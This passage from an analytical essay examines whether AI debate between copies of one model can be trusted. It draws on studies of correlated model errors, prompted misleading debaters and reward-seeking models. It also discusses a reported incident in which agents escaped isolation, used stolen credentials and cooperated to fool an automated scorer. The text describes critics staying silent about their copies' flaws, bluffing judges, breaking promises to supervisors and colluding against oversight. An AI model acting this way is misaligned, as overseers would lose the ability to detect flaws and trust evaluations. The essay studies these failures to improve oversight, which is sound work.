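The wrong labels may all concern the same behaviour. Suppose the judge labels 10,000 outputs with an error rate of 1%, and the unintended goal affects 100 of them. The judge could get all 100 wrong and every other output right. The average error rate would meet the bound, but training would reward the unintended behaviour every time it appeared. Copies that share the goal have a reason to produce this pattern, and copies that share a blind spot could produce it by accident. Outputs need to be acceptable on every input, and a low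 average error rate does not guarantee that.

Someone defending the safety case could reply that the debaters should also train on the outputs the adversary finds. The 1% limit would then apply to those outputs as a group, and the judge would get about one of the 100 wrong. This is a good reply if the developer has an exploration guarantee for them. But although the developer most needs the guarantee for these outputs, it would also be hardest to get for them, because copies with an unintended goal have the most reason to hold back on them.

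Later corrections also depend on somebody discovering the mistake. If the developer relies on more debates between the same copies, a flaw that the copies didn't mention the first time may stay hidden.

The stakes also depend on what the trained model will do. If it will edit an interest calculation that people check every month, they can probably undo a bad edit and retrain the model before it does much damage. If the same labels train an agent that can release code to a payment system without review, its first bad edit might be very expensive, and every copy of the agent could make the same one. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their argument covers such uses. They suggest having the model generate several candidate actions and running debates on them before it acts, which could reduce the number of errors. But a critic that shares the agent's goal could stay silent about every candidate.

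## Tests and observations of models that share a goal

Experiments can partly answer whether training would make a silent critic speak up. In the closest test so far, Kenton and colleagues told one or both debaters to mislead the judge and then trained them as usual.

### Debaters told to mislead

The task was again competition mathematics. The researchers prompted the proposer to give a wrong final answer. In some runs they also prompted the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. The rewards stayed the same. A critic that followed this prompt when the solution was wrong would behave like a colluding copy.

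At first both players roughly followed their instructions. The proposer jumped to answers that its own working didn't support, and sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. The critic often missed obvious errors or conceded that plainly flawed mathematics was correct.

Training then brought the proposer back to about the same peak accuracy as with an ordinary prompt, whether or not it faced a critic. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the proposer could win votes more easily by solving the problem than by making a wrong answer convincing. When both players were told to mislead, the proposer still did about as well as in an ordinary debate, but the judge's verdicts were less reliable. Late in training, the critic misled the judge by bluffing and claiming arithmetic errors that didn't exist.

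One reason may be that the critic's prompt conflicted with its reward only part of the time. The critic lost votes when it defended a wrong solution, but could win some by attacking a right one. As the proposer's accuracy rises from 30% to 70%, the share of debates in which the prompt and the reward conflict falls from 70% to 30%, so the critic has less and less reason to abandon the prompt.

The researchers tested two misleading players only with the weakened judge, which could not reason before its verdict. Critics with ordinary prompts also bluffed against that judge, so the prompt can't fully explain the bluffing. The measure of the judge's reliability falls both when a critic hides real flaws and when it makes up false ones, so it can't show how often the critic was still covering for the proposer.

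Kenton and colleagues call this a "relatively mild stress test" and leave misbehaviour learned in training to future work. A prompt adds a few lines of instruction to a model that can already solve problems and usually tries to. Right answers were never very rare, so training had plenty to reward. A learned goal might shape the critic's private reasoning in every debate and make honest objections far rarer. A critic with its own goal might also have a stake in what happens after the verdict, which the prompted critic did not.

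### Arguing against a shared belief

Copies have the same beliefs as well as the same goals, so in many debates one of them has to argue for something that neither believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether arguing against its own beliefs puts a debater at a disadvantage in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They asked four language models 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped those on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. The models debated these questions against one another, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

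Debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when a version of GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that one model had written for opposite answers, it gave higher ratings to the arguments that went against the writer's own belief, particularly for clarity and relevance. The debaters may have been more persuasive when defending their beliefs because the judge shared those beliefs. If most language models favor the same answer to a dilemma, the debater defending that answer has an advantage regardless of its arguments. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge's prior beliefs can affect its verdicts.

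These debates were between different models, but the result suggests what could happen between copies. If both copies believe that the rounding on line 41 caused the failure, the proposer has to defend a claim it doesn't believe, and the critic has the advantage. If both believe that somebody chose a bad tolerance, the critic has to argue against its own belief, and the proposer has the advantage even though it is wrong.

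Suppose the side that both copies believe wins 60% of debates, and their belief is right in 90% of cases. The judge is then right 58% of the time overall, but only 40% of the time when the copies are wrong. The study can't provide real figures because its questions had no right answers, but it does give a reason to measure how often models are wrong about the same question.

### How often models make the same mistakes

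Two accurate models can agree often without sharing mistakes, because both are usually right. If each is right on 90% of questions and they err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance. On a simple version of this measure, two such models that agreed on 91% of questions would score 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The researchers' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

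Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the Llama model was the more accurate of the two. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. Goel and colleagues name debate as a setting to study next.

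The problem could affect the judge as well as the critic. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data. A false belief shared by all three would be especially hard to expose.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the researchers estimate the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

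n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

These three judges provide about 1.4 votes' worth of information. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise found that nine judges from seven model families provided about two.

Hossain and colleagues also trained two small judges that differed only in the random seed used in training. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different small models. The three leading models thus had more errors in common than these near-copies did. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but some of the common errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every accurate judge look wrong on the same items.

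All this weakens the case for a critic from another model family, but how much it matters depends on how often each model errs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

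P(both accept it) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose again that the proposer and the critic each miss a quarter of flaws. The share that both miss is 6% if their misses are uncorrelated and 13% if the correlation is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share only to 11%. A critic that misses a tenth of flaws reduces it to 7%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36.

The paper measured those two correlations in 15 open models. They averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. These figures come from simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With a second type of classifier, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. Individual pairs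 ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A developer choosing a critic would therefore do better to look for one that misses few flaws than to rely on picking one from a different family.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no answer key, in which the developer asks each model about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. In the tolerance case, the statements could be that the rounding on line 41 accounts for the gap and that it doesn't. The check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' written answers. It can't catch two models that consistently give the same false answer, and a critic hiding a flaw could pass by keeping its answers consistent.

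In all these experiments, the models judged material they were given and weren't rewarded for finding faults. A critic rewarded for finding faults may look harder. The correlations therefore give reason to expect shared blind spots in debate, but don't show how large they would be.

### Models that learn to please their grader

Before some debates about moral dilemmas, Carro and colleagues told the models that the judge's opinions conflicted with theirs, then let them choose a side. The models tended to choose the judge's side over their own. If a critic that is free to agree or object does the same, its choice may reflect what it expects the judge to like.

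Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to its rewards, can strengthen this tendency. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They wanted to find out whether the model was trying to do what its developers intended or what it thought its grader would reward. They had to separate these two motives because both usually lead to the same behaviour.

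They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For another copy, they reversed the two preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool in a coding task, although they needed it to finish. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

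The researchers ran similar comparisons on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, although the trend was weak or mixed on some sets. The models' choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

In a debate, the judge is the grader. If the copies care only about the current debate, a critic that wants to please the grader therefore has reason to expose a flaw honestly, as long as it has noticed the flaw and expects the judge to understand its objection.

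The critic's incentive to win has a worse effect when the copies share a blind spot, because it leads to judge hacking. The critic finds no real flaw to report but is still rewarded for winning the verdict. If a win is worth 1 and the judge believes an invented bug 30% of the time, inventing one earns the critic 0.3 on average, while admitting it found nothing earns close to zero.

The result is little evidence of how copies with a goal beyond the debate would behave. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that want approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect something else, such as by avoiding modification. Their test can't distinguish the two, because both follow the grader while it has power over them. A critic of the second kind might win honestly in most debates and stay silent in the few that threaten its goal.

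The method could still help to find such a critic. Drexler suggested restarting a copy with something changed, and a developer could do this by telling one run of the critic that the verdict will be used in training. But models sometimes recognise such statements as a test, which is one reason Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning to instil the beliefs. A developer could fine-tune two copies of the critic on documents that disagree about what happens to the verdicts, then compare how often each reports flaws the developer already knows about. If the copy that expected verdicts to lead to penalties reported fewer, it would probably have a goal beyond winning.

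### Instances that cooperated without being told to

The clearest example of copies cooperating comes from agents taking a test at OpenAI in July 2026. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 95% of these were instances of one research model. Over several days, the agents worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer, although they had not been instructed to cooperate.

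Some agents risked their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. This matters for debate because a critic that values its copies' success as much as its own has less reason to expose them. Another concern is that every model tested in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* sometimes acted to protect another model without being asked.

The sacrifices may have been smaller than they look. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and several that volunteered believed they had already spoiled their own chance of passing. One agent that still expected to pass called off its experiment because the risk was too high. Training may also have contributed to the cooperation, as one researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The incident therefore doesn't show that sharing the same weights was enough to make them cooperate.

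The agents also had much more to gain from cooperation than two debaters do, because a way to fool the scorer could help all of them and one agent's pass didn't make another fail. If an experiment raises each of 1,000 agents' chances of passing by one percentage point, the group gains ten passes on average and loses at most one. Two debaters with constant-sum rewards gain nothing as a pair from the critic's silence, unless they value something outside the game.

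Debaters also have little opportunity to plan, because they exchange only a few short speeches in front of the judge. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, assigned one another work and argued about who should take risks. The limited exchange in a debate should prevent elaborate schemes, but a critic can still leave line 41 out of its critique without receiving a message from its copy.

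Debate training rewards a critic for exposing its copy's flaws, but these agents had no comparable reward for reporting one another. OpenAI has said that agents had also used unauthorised message boards during training since May, so training that doesn't set instances against each other may not discourage cooperation.

### Models that audit other models

The investigators had far too much text to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5% of the agents they were investigating were instances of the same model. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the ..." whose transcript it was reviewing.

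*Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a case in which a second opinion made a review worse. An analysing agent failed to clearly identify another agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second analysing agent then suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the action had "approval from the board", which was the message board where agents were planning the attack.

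A proposer's confident explanation of why the old tolerance was wrong might mislead a critic in the same way. But unlike a critic in a debate, the analysing agents weren't rewarded for finding fault. Wijk and colleagues report that better prompts helped somewhat. They noticed no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but aren't confident that they would have detected one.

A model also tends to judge its own work more leniently in the conversation that produced it than in a new one. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by having models rate code and other actions both ways. In a new conversation, models rated a working code fix above a broken one 99% of the time. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated its fix in the next turn and to 89% when it did so in the same turn. In one setting, reviewing its own work in the same conversation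 made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files. Giving the model more room to reason did not reliably help.

Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. This is encouraging for debate between copies, because a critic can receive the proposer's solution in a new conversation, as if a user had sent it. Sharing weights does not by itself seem to cause this kind of leniency. Khullar and colleagues think it is unlikely to have the same causes as deliberate collusion, so removing the leniency would not stop a critic that chose to protect its copy.

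The audits by Hall and Thompson, which caught most misbehaviour but also raised many false alarms, don't rule out that possibility either. In most of their examples of agents hiding their abilities, researchers had told the model to sabotage a task and later edited the instruction out of its reasoning. Like the misleading prompts in the mathematics debates, these examples may be easier to catch than a goal the model learned for itself. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model will faithfully audit another model from the same company.
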